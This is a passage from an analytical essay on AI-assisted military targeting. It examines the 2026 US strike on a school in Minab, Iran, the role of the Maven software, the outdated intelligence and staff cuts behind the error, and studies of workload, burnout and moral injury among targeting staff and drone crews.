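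It would probably have attacked fewer of them, though. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army reserved such attacks for senior commanders and built a case against each one by hand, which took a long time. Lavender made such attacks practical against tens of thousands of junior members. On this account, commanders decided how many civilian deaths to accept in each attack, and the software increased the number of attacks they could make.

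### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. By the White House's count, reported by Klare, they had hit more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's total. The White House called them all legitimate military targets, but news organisations reported the destruction of civilian buildings.

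Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped his staff sift through vast amounts of data in seconds. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

Accounts of what Claude did inside Maven differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which language models scanned and summarised documents. According to that article, the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed ones that analysts had already listed. US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, so some reports may have confused targets hit with targets suggested. A program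 that only ranked an existing list could also be described as suggesting every target on it, even though it found none of them.

The public figures for Maven's accuracy are old and cover only one task. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since then, but its accuracy with tanks is a poor guide to how often it would wrongly recommend a building as a target. The Pentagon has published no figure for that error rate in Iran.

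### The school in Minab

Minab is a town of about 80,000 people in southern Iran, near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The American and Israeli strikes began at 9.45 a.m. on a Saturday, a school day. The provincial governor said the school was attacked an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey building and its grounds.

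The missiles seem to have hit their intended targets. TimesLIVE's *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. The explosions destroyed the school and hit at least six buildings in the compound next door. Reuters found no other strikes within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March, which suggests that US forces had chosen these specific buildings.

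Counts of the dead vary. In March, Iran's ambassador in Geneva said that 150 pupils had died, and the Iranian Red Crescent put the total at 175. Bloomberg estimated 120 children and nearly 200 people in June, then at least 123 children and more than 150 people in September. *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color, gives the most detailed breakdown. It lists 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, 156 people in all. Many reports call the school a girls' school, but by this count 73 of the dead pupils were boys. One father told EFE that he had searched morgues and hospitals for four days before finding the remains of his son Ali.

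Bloomberg calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of this century for children.

### An entry nobody corrected

US intelligence had identified the site years earlier as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. By 2017, walls divided the school from the base, and the two had separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also appeared in a local business listing and had a website with dozens of photos of its pupils.

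An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the remarks never reached a commander, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

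The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Decoder reports that its automated replacement is years behind schedule and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Government Accountability Office warned about the system's deficiencies in 2020, so the military had good reason to expect errors like the one in Minab.

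In February 2026, planners wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. The school went into Maven with its old label, alongside other potential targets, and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But commercial images from 2018 already showed the playground. The military's images may have been older than reported or less clear, or people may not have recognised a school in them.

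### The unpublished investigation

Cooper ordered an investigation, led by an Air Force general from outside Central Command. By 11 March the New York Times had reported the investigation's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. The general submitted the report in April, and it went to Central Command for review. In May, Cooper linked the explosion to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives. But in July President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

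In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to consider it a war crime. It said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission was not siding with Iran, since it also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports.

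In October, advisers to defence secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff they intended to hold back the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days from the report's completion to send it to the Armed Services Committee. Officials involved say the work has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon still calls the investigation ongoing, which could delay that deadline.

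ABC Color reported on 27 November that, more than three weeks after the elections, the Pentagon had still not published its findings or publicly accepted responsibility. That week, a Tehran court had held the first hearing in a civil case in which victims' relatives are seeking compensation from Washington.

### Why nobody stopped the strike

The outdated database entry is the best-supported explanation, because anyone can check the old satellite images and the archived website. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. Officials also told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting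 had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

The old entry explains how the school got onto the target list, but not why nobody removed it. Military lawyers scrutinise such lists, and staff would normally check the targets again in the last day or two before an attack.

The reviewers may have had too little time. Officials involved in the inquiry say that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first day compressed the time for finalising targets. That could explain why the last reviews failed, but not why the earlier ones did. The United States had been compiling its list of Iranian targets for decades, and analysts had looked at this building several times since 2019, when no attack was imminent. The school was also a fixed target, unlike a rocket launcher, which might drive away in 15 minutes.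 The hurry came from the date the government had chosen for the war and from its wish to hit everything before Iran could respond.

The mistake may also have been missed because the people most likely to notice it were gone. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams and cut their staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Such teams map where civilians live and work, assess how many may be present and suggest ways to attack that put them at less risk. None of their members reviewed the Minab site, partly because so few were left and leaders had decided not to involve them in planning. Their reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

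The last explanation is that staff relied too much on the software. Klare describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. Officials involved in the inquiry later said some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

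Maven may have met every requirement of its contract while its users counted on a check that did not exist. In most experiments on automation bias, people accept a wrong answer from a machine, but some of Central Command's staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check that was never part of its role. Albergotti's claim in March that the speculation about AI had turned out to be wrong now looks too confident, although nobody has shown that the software introduced the error.

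These explanations are compatible. The old entry put the school on the list, and haste, staff cuts and misplaced trust in Maven may each have removed a chance to take it off.

### Which checks would have caught it

Adding reviewers helps only if they look at different evidence. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of wrong entries, using separate sources. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss an error with probability

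0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

If all three read the same database entry, and it wrongly describes a school as a naval facility, they will probably all miss the error. Giving a lawyer more time to study that entry will not help.

| Check | What it would have turned up | Would it have caught the school? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the database entry more slowly | The old label | Almost certainly not |
| Searching other intelligence tools | The analyst's remarks from 2019 | Probably |
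| Comparing a new satellite image with an old one | New walls, a separate entrance and playground markings | Very probably |
| Searching the web or a business directory | The school's website and listing | Very probably |
| Watching the site on a school morning | Some of its 403 pupils arriving | Almost certainly |

The answers in the last column are judgements, since no one has rerun the review. Several of these checks would have been cheap. If a web search and a look at a new image took ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take

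1,000 × 10 ÷ 60 = 167 hours,

which is about 14 twelve-hour shifts. Fourteen people could have done it in a day. The one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team would have needed two weeks.

The ease of checking also matters legally, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. A ten-minute search seems to have been feasible, since the building had stood there for years. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the organisation's Washington director, Sarah Yager, says the findings show a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

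Software could have done much of this work. Some targeting experts want programs to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This supports the advocates' view that software can make targeting safer as well as faster, though no figures have been published on how many errors the functions miss or how many false alarms they raise.

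American doctrine also includes target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. This step is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. If staff skipped it to save time, the case against haste is much stronger, but if they vetted the target and still approved the school, more time for the same procedure might not have helped.

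A slower process would therefore probably have hit the school too if it relied on the same database. If a slower process had given staff time to consult other sources, they would probably have spared the school, and a fast process with those checks built in might have done so too. Central Command might have used the hours Maven saved for such checks, but the rush to prepare the first day's attack left less time for them.

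### What would show that speed kills civilians

The Minab strike shows one way a hurried campaign can kill civilians, but a single case cannot show how often this happens. The UN mission said another American attack that day may have been a war crime, and there may be mistakes that nobody has investigated.

Civilians also die when the pace is slow. By September, the US was striking Iran only occasionally, during a supposed ceasefire. On September 1, a strike killed five civilians at and around a wedding in the port town of Kuhestak, the youngest aged four, according to Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*. The US said it had meant to hit a nearby communications tower. Vice President JD Vance promised an investigation, but there has been no sign of one.

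To find out whether haste makes mistakes more likely, investigators would need the error rate per strike at different speeds of review. For every strike, they would record how long people spent checking the target, how old the newest image was and whether the strike hit what it was supposed to. They would then compare similar targets, because simply comparing the first day with the thirtieth could mislead. The first day's list probably contained many fixed sites that analysts had known about for years, whereas later lists may have had more launchers found that morning.

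The war with Iran was probably large enough for a study comparing how often strikes hit the wrong target after long and short reviews. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. If 1% of strikes hit the wrong target after an hour's review and 2% did after five minutes, investigators would need about 2,300 strikes with each review time to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

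Even at a constant error rate, more strikes mean more mistakes. In Iran, speed added mistakes in this way only if a slower staff would have attacked fewer than 13,000 targets, instead of taking longer to attack them all. The officers' accounts from Gaza suggest that a slower staff there would have attacked fewer targets. To measure this effect, investigators would have to estimate how many targets a staff without the software would have chosen.

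Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military has published error rates for these wars broken down by how quickly people reviewed targets. If Maven records when each user opens and approves a target, the Pentagon already has some of the data needed to calculate them. It would also need a reliable count of mistaken strikes, which is hard to produce with so few civilian-harm staff left.

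## Workload, fatigue and strain on military staff

The people who checked targets for the first day of the war with Iran did not choose the date or the length of the target list. They had a lot of work and little control over its pace. Research on stress at work suggests that this combination harms workers, apart from its effect on the checks.

### Demand and control

Robert Karasek, an American sociologist, set out the demand-control model of work stress in 1979. Demands are the amount of work, its difficulty and its speed. Control is the worker's say over how to do the work, including the timing, order and pace of tasks. The model predicts the most strain where demands are heavy and workers have little control. A head chef and a worker on a fast assembly line may be equally busy, but the chef can reorder the dishes or ask someone to take over the sauces, while the assembly worker has to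 keep up with the belt.

Workload here means how demanding a task feels at the time, and strain means exhaustion, anxiety and poor sleep that build up over weeks. Either can be high without the other, since a hard day's work can be satisfying and dull work on a rotating night shift can wear people out.

| | Little control over timing, order and pace | More control |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy demands | Target analyst with a machine-fed queue | Junior officer running a mosaic cell |
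| Lighter demands | Drone pilot on a quiet watch | Planner with a week |

A planner can work on the difficult part in the morning, ask a colleague about it and wait until the next day to decide. An analyst has to check whatever the software sends next, and a puzzling target delays all the ones after it. A drone pilot may watch an empty road for hours without having chosen the road or the shift. When a strike begins, the demands rise sharply and the pilot's job becomes more like the analyst's.

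The junior officer's job is the hardest to classify. In the CSBA design, the officer writes the task order, sets the acceptable risk and picks a plan, which is a lot of authority for a lieutenant. But the software offers only a few plans, jamming can change which units the officer commands, and the enemy sets much of the pace. If the officer cannot slow that pace, the job belongs in the same category as the analyst's.

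Devitt argues from research on civilian workplaces that mosaic warfare will strain the people in it. Letting workers set the timing, order and speed of their tasks reduces strain, which she considers "at odds with" the accelerated decisions that Clark and colleagues want. This is a prediction, since no military has fielded a mosaic force for researchers to study. It also does not establish how different kinds of control compare, which matters because mosaic warfare would give junior officers more say over what to attempt but less over how quickly to decide.

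Research on drone crews suggests that support from teammates and leaders protects against burnout. An officer in a mosaic force whose units change every hour would have less of that support, and the staff of a much smaller headquarters might too.

### A safety scorecard for AI at work

Devitt wants militaries to look for these problems before they deploy a system, using a scorecard from the Australian state of New South Wales. The state's Centre for Work Health and Safety published it in 2021, after its researchers consulted AI experts, safety professionals, regulators and organisations that used AI. Those experts thought AI would probably affect workers most through their psychological health. The researchers found little evidence that organisations planned for any effects beyond the process or product they meant to change.

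An employer using the scorecard rates each risk on a list. The risks fall under three headings: the human condition, which includes wellbeing and fairness; worker safety, which includes reliability and privacy; and oversight, which covers whether people can understand and challenge the system and who answers for it. The framework behind the scorecard covers a system from first idea through development to everyday use.

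Devitt adds military examples to some of the risks. People may lose skills, like pilots who no longer fly enough hours by hand to cope in an emergency. Staff may also use a tool for the wrong job. In one of her examples, a program meant to spot civilians passing near a target ends up selecting everyone in the area as a target. In another, a language model turns intelligence into recommended orders, and the staff have no way to check them before passing them on, so they have responsibility but very little control.

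The scorecard can prompt useful questions, but a commander cannot use it to work out how many targets an analyst can safely check in a shift. Assessments of psychological risk depend on the situation and on people's own accounts, so two assessors may rate the same headquarters differently. A military would also have to adapt the scorecard because an army under attack, unlike a civilian employer, cannot stop work when conditions become unsafe.

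Workplace safety law has limited force in war, but Devitt points to a 2013 UK Supreme Court judgment. The court said it would be easier to find that the Ministry of Defence had breached its duty of care in decisions about training or equipment made before deployment, when there was time to assess the risks. Buying software that sends analysts more targets than they can check seems to be that kind of decision.

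### Surveys of drone crews

Most of the evidence on people who do this kind of work comes from American drone crews, who watch screens in shifts and help kill people far away. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compares two US Air Force surveys. The table also includes a later study of drone crews and a survey of intelligence analysts.

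| Group | People surveyed | High distress | Post-traumatic stress symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crews, 2010 | 670 | About 20% | 5% |
| Drone crews, 2012 | 1,094 | 10.7% | 1.6% |
| Drone crews exposed to a traumatic event, published 2019 | 715 | Not reported | 6.15% |
| Active-duty intelligence analysts, published 2019 | 1,717 | 19% | Not reported |

Distress among drone crews roughly halved between the first two surveys, although the share working evening or night shifts rose from 43% to 82%. If distress depended only on night shifts, it would have risen. But the switch from paper forms in 2010 to a website in 2012 may explain part of the fall. Only about half the crews responded in 2012, and the most exhausted may have been the least likely to complete a 20-minute questionnaire.

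In 2012, drone crews complained mainly about too few people, extra duties and paperwork, rotating shifts and long hours. An earlier Air Force study likewise linked stress more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat exposure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Killing people cannot be the only source of stress in this work, because 48% of sensor operators on the unarmed Global Hawk reported high stress in that study, compared with 46% of pilots of the armed Predator and Reaper drones.

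Devitt gives 6.15% as the share of remote pilots with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). But the figure comes from *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), which included only crew members who had experienced at least one traumatic event through their work. The rate for all drone crews may well be lower. About 44 of the 715 people in the study met the symptom criteria in an online questionnaire, which is not a diagnosis. Devitt does stress that most remote pilots do their jobs without suffering PTSD or moral injury.

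Rates also depend on how researchers count. The 1.6% in the 2012 survey is the share who scored at least 50 on a scale from 17 to 85. Another study of 1,084 Air Force drone operators counted those with a particular pattern of symptoms and found a rate of 4.3%. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a medical review, cites a rate of 8.2% within 24 months among US Army drone operators.

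The PTSD rate alone can understate the strain on drone crews. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (2019) found no probable cases of PTSD among British crews and no higher risk of mental health problems than in other British military groups. But 20% had moderate symptoms of depression, and 70% said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning.

### Analysts are a closer match

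A Maven user has more in common with the Air Force's intelligence analysts than with its pilots. The analysts in the 2019 survey worked in the Distributed Common Ground System, a network of units that supplies commanders with intelligence around the clock and helps direct precision strikes. Among those on active duty, 29% reported high emotional exhaustion, compared with 25% in the Air National Guard and 14% in the Reserve. Exhaustion and distress were higher than in other military communities. The analysts blamed understaffing, long hours, too much work and poor communication within the organisation.

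Trauma seems to be a smaller part of the strain on intelligence operators. In one survey, 2.5% of them reported PTSD symptoms, compared with 2% of other personnel in the same units, though the operators were more distressed overall.

These surveys of drone crews offer only an analogy for a headquarters staff making fast, machine-assisted decisions. A drone crew may follow one man for weeks and then watch him die, while someone checking a list in Maven may see only a label and a building. The crews' PTSD rates could therefore overstate the risk of PTSD among headquarters staff. Their exhaustion rates could understate the risk of exhaustion, because a crew does not have to judge a hundred targets in a shift. None of the surveys compared people making decisions at different speeds.

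The evidence on schedules and staffing probably carries over best, because headquarters also run day and night and can be short of people. It only partly supports Devitt's argument about pace. Rotating shifts take away people's control over when they work, but the crews complained more about hours and staffing than about having to decide quickly.

In the defence act for 2026, Congress ordered a study (Army Times, *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots*, January 2026) that may provide better evidence on analysts. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, it must cover intelligence support staff as well as drone crews, and burnout as well as PTSD. It might still exclude planners and commanders who never work with drones.

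### Long hours and lost sleep

A post staffed day and night takes 168 hours a week. Four people can cover it by working 42 hours each, but three would have to work 56. In the study of 715 drone crew members, those who worked 51 hours or more had greater odds of meeting the criteria for PTSD. Long hours may not be the whole cause, since people who work more may also see more deaths. But a military that uses software to justify cutting a team from four to three could push the remaining staff past 51 hours.

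The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field* notes that longer hours leave less time for sleep and that rotating shifts disrupt the sleep people do get. Crew rest rules help only if commanders follow them, and in Air Force special operations, commanders have had to waive them so that drone crews could work extended shifts.

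A long campaign creates a different problem from a frantic first day. If ten people working 12-hour shifts had checked every target in Iran, they would have had about seven minutes for each on the first day and about 21 at the campaign's average rate. The slower pace is much more bearable, but the campaign lasted 38 days, and 12-hour shifts add up to 60 hours a week even with two days off.

Tired analysts may not notice that they need help. In the experiment on undersea threats, tired people grew more confident in their false alarms. An analyst who did the same might feel less need for a second look at the lorry loaded with pipes.

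The drone force's growth also suggests that useful technology can create more work than it saves. The Air Force flew 5 round-the-clock drone patrols in 2004 and 65 in 2014. It then aimed to have enough crews by 2024 to give them breaks from combat. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a federal audit, found that the Air Force had missed its staffing goals and was not tracking progress towards the 2024 goal.

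Kunce and Jackson argue in *Warrior Ethos in Hybrid War* that decisions at machine speed demand mental endurance as well as physical fitness, and they want resilience training throughout a military career. They also cite research showing that most service members cope well on standard deployments. Training could help when the enemy sets the pace, but when a headquarters has created the overload, changing the shifts or shortening the queue would deal with the cause.

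### What the software takes away

Software can make these jobs easier, and staff who have to retype map coordinates overnight would probably welcome it. Drone crews in the 2010 survey listed badly designed workstations and inefficient computer procedures among their main sources of stress, and the 82nd Airborne's soldiers might say the same.

*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) measured the workload of writing a report on an electronic target by hand. Four analysts did the task and then filled in a NASA workload questionnaire, rating its mental demand at 6.0 out of 7 and its time pressure at 4.3. The researchers expect software that finds the relevant passages of doctrine to reduce the mental effort. That is plausible, but the ratings come from only four people and describe the work without the software.

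Whether software makes an analyst's work easier depends on how the saved time is used. Suppose an analyst receives 20 reports an hour and spends three minutes on each, two copying and searching and one deciding. If software does the copying and searching, the reports take 20 minutes instead of the full hour, leaving 40 minutes for difficult cases or rest. But a commander could instead send the analyst 60 reports an hour, which would fill the hour again, with 60 decisions instead of 20 and no routine work between them.

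The Pentagon's published figures on Maven don't show which of these is happening.

*A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) provides some of the best experimental evidence. It uses data from two teams of American soldiers, 28 in total, who drove and fought with crewed and robotic vehicles in a simulator. Each team completed ten missions over five days. In half of the missions, software suggested when to switch tasks and let the soldiers pass work to one another.

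The researchers put workload and performance on comparable scales and subtracted one from the other:

efficiency = performance − workload.

Performance depended on how quickly the team finished. With the software, the average score rose from −0.27 to −0.07 in one team and from −0.70 to 0.00 in the other. These gains are encouraging, but they do not show that the soldiers felt less burdened, because a team can raise its score either by finding the work easier or by working just as hard and finishing sooner.

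Commanders benefited much less than drivers and gunners, but there were only four commanders, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It is still a concern for mosaic warfare, which would depend heavily on commanders managing many units. The team whose members knew each other less well gained more, which might be encouraging for a force that repeatedly puts strangers together. But there were only two teams, so any other difference between them could explain the result.

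Automation that reduces one team member's workload may not reduce another's. In an experiment with 240 people in simulated vehicles, automation significantly reduced the drivers' workload. The lookouts' workload was higher and did not change, even though the lead lookout received alerts from target-detecting AI in some of the drives. A military could therefore automate much of an operation and leave the person who checks the targets as busy as before.

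### What the Air Force measured in DASH

During the second sprint of the Air Force's DASH experiments, the 711th Human Performance Wing recorded workload, performance and teamwork, according to the U.S. Department of War. The wing is the part of the Air Force's research laboratory that studies how people work. The department's announcement gives no workload figures.

Those figures would be informative because the organisers made the task hard. Ohlund, the colonel in charge, said the scenario kept operators "saturated with a realistic workload", DefenseScoop reported. If operators felt less burdened with the software even then, its supporters would have good evidence for it.

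Officials have described the effect on workload only in general terms. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost, who leads the laboratory's work on DASH, as saying after a later sprint that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". Participants in the third sprint also told Henley that the tools saved time. But AFCEA reported that decisions became available "faster and faster" during the experiments. The faster pace could use up the time saved. A two-week event is also too short to show how months of night shifts would affect staff.

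### Staffs in Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine's drone operators have more experience of this kind of war than almost anyone, but there appears to be no published survey of their exhaustion or distress. Sims's *War Without Recovery* describes Ukrainian infantry at the front, who get no break from danger in which to recover. It cites research showing that unpredictable and uncontrollable stress causes the most strain, which fits the demand-control model. However, the experience of infantry under fire is a poor guide to the strain on staff officers in Florida.

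Central Command says AI has improved its analysts' work in the Iran operations. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, that software screened the data first so that people could concentrate on analysis and verification. That work would probably be better than sorting reports by hand, if the analysts had enough time to do it.

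In the first week of the war, Central Command asked for more military intelligence officers at its headquarters in Tampa for at least 100 days, and probably until September, according to an internal message cited in LB.ua's *Politico* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico story. The president had first spoken of a four-week war. The request shows that the software had not removed the need for more people, though a war of that size would have needed extra staff anyway.

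*'Too much, for too long'* (Ynet, 2026) reports that by August senior commanders were warning that the campaign was straining troops, ships and weapons stockpiles. Their warning concerned the whole force rather than its targeting staff. In November, former officials suggested that the people behind the targeting systems may have been unable to keep up. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes one of them, Steven Feldstein, now at a think tank, calling the time for reviewing intelligence "exceedingly small". He was discussing the risk of mistaken strikes rather than the health of the staff. The pace may have eased, since Central Command had reportedly run through most of its target list by July.

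Speed protected some personnel even if it strained others. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). The benefit to an aircrew warned in time to avoid a missile battery far outweighs the harm of a hard shift to an analyst. That is a good reason to send warnings quickly, but not to rush the review of a target that won't move, such as a building.

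Nobody appears to have published measurements of exhaustion, distress or sleep among staff using Maven or any other machine-speed command system in a war. The military could collect them fairly easily, since the Air Force already surveys its analysts. It could give the same questionnaire to Maven users and to staff doing similar work by hand, and record everyone's hours. If 29% of one group and 39% of the other were exhausted, a survey of about 350 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

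A headquarters could also test the demand-control model in a long exercise. Half the analysts would receive targets as fast as the software produced them, while the others would call up the next one when they were ready. Both groups would have the same software, hours and number of targets to finish per shift. If the analysts who set their own pace slept better and caught more planted errors, the military could protect its staff by changing a setting in the software.

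## Moral injury and blame

Shorter shifts can help an exhausted analyst but won't do much for one who learns that a building they approved as a target was a school. That analyst may feel guilty for years, and may also take the public blame for a mistake that many other people helped to cause.

### What moral injury is

Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston, coined the term because post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not seem to explain what was wrecking his patients' lives. He thought PTSD described reactions that make sense while people are trying to kill you but persist after the danger has passed.

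A veteran may have PTSD if they drop to the floor when a car backfires, or a moral injury if they can't bear to hold their own child after approving a strike that killed a child. *Conscientious Centaurs*, by the US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander (2025), lists fear, flashbacks and a strong startle response as typical of PTSD, and sorrow, regret, shame and alienation as typical of moral injury. Guilt and loss of trust occur in both, and one person can have both conditions.

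The difference between PTSD and moral injury matters for people who fight remotely. The American psychiatric manual allows a PTSD diagnosis only after exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Drone operators often fall outside that definition because nobody is threatening them, according to *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*. A survey that counts only PTSD could therefore miss much of their distress. But as of early 2024, neither of the main diagnostic manuals included moral injury, according to *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, and researchers still disagree about how to separate it from PTSD.

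They also disagree about whose failure moral injury describes. Shay meant a betrayal of what is right by someone in legitimate authority in a high-stakes situation. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* describes how an influential 2009 paper expanded the definition to include people's own acts and acts they witnessed, and moved attention from relations with leaders to damage inside the person. The analyst who approved the school might feel guilty about the approval, betrayed by the superiors who set the deadline, or both. A military that asks only about guilt may offer the analyst therapy without changing the deadline.

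### How researchers measure it

People taking the Moral Injury Events Scale rate how strongly they agree, from 1 to 6, with nine statements such as "I am troubled by having witnessed others' immoral acts". That statement combines an event with a reaction to it, so somebody who witnessed immoral acts without lasting distress and somebody who witnessed none might both disagree.

Newer questionnaires try to separate events from their effects. The Moral Injury Outcome Scale first asks people whether they have been through various kinds of event. Those who have then answer 14 questions about shame and broken trust, and others about how their symptoms affect daily life, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *Moral Distress and Moral Injury*.

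Another questionnaire, the Moral Injury and Distress Scale, has a recommended cut-off of 27 points. Norman reports in *Background on Moral Injury* that about 70% of people who screened positive at that cut-off had clinically significant mental health symptoms. Because the rest did not, a positive score is a reason to talk to someone rather than a diagnosis.

Far more people face morally challenging situations than suffer a measurable moral injury. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, 504 people, or 26% of the sample, said they had faced such a situation on deployment. Only eight of them reached the study's cut-off for moral injury, which is 1.6% of those exposed and about 0.4% of the whole sample. Swedish deployments may have little in common with the work of an American targeting staff, and a different questionnaire would give a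 different rate, but the gap between exposure and injury is very large.

People can suffer moral injury even when they obey the rules. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* points out that soldiers who follow their rules of engagement, and medical staff who follow their codes of ethics, may still feel that they did something wrong.

### Cooked apples

When soldiers kill civilians, militaries tend to blame a few "bad apples", who did it deliberately, or "mad apples", who had lost the ability to judge. The political scientist Neta Crawford argues that blaming individuals hides how often the deaths come from the organisation's own rules, procedures, training and choice of weapons. Devitt adds "cooked apples", decent people whom a military places in decision systems that leave them little real choice, and who then get the blame, blame themselves, or both.

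An officer with 30 seconds to approve a strike, a yellow box to look at and no way to question it would be a good candidate for moral injury and blame. The officer's name is on the approval, even though the officer barely meets Devitt's three conditions for responsibility.

Devitt assumes that a military can itself be morally responsible. Some philosophers object that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. Her argument can hold without this assumption, because particular people chose the software, cut the staff and set the date of the attack, and they can be held responsible for those choices. In practice they are difficult to identify, since each may have controlled only a small part of the outcome.

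She describes two ways in which working with AI could cause moral injury. In the first, the operator becomes an "extreme moral witness", who experiences the target's humanity so intensely that harming them violates the operator's own beliefs. Careful oversight can make this more likely. A crew that watches a house for a week to learn when the children are home is doing what the law requires, and may come to know the family by sight. *The Distance Paradox*, an article on the crews of Britain's Reaper drones, discusses how this visual intimacy can lead crews to see targets as human again. Alexander cites a former commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, who said the fighting was 18 inches away, the distance to the screen, rather than 8,000 miles.

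Devitt wants operators to be morally engaged without becoming indifferent or suffering moral injury. She suggests borrowing from social media companies, which use software to remove disturbing material before human moderators see it. Software could assess some of the damage after a strike, shorten the footage an operator has to watch, or share it among a team.

Showing operators less could spare them a great deal, but somebody has to check the damage to see whether the strike killed civilians. An operator who sees only a tidy summary may also find the next strike easier to approve. Devitt leaves each country to decide how much its operators should see. A fast headquarters may make that decision by accident, because a reviewer with a few minutes per target sees only a label and a roof. That reviewer is unlikely to become an extreme moral witness, but could easily take the blame for a strike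 they hardly understood.

### Moral crumple zones

A moral crumple zone is the position of a human operator who takes the blame for a failure that the wider automated system largely caused. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator can protect the technology's reputation by absorbing this blame, whereas the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again.

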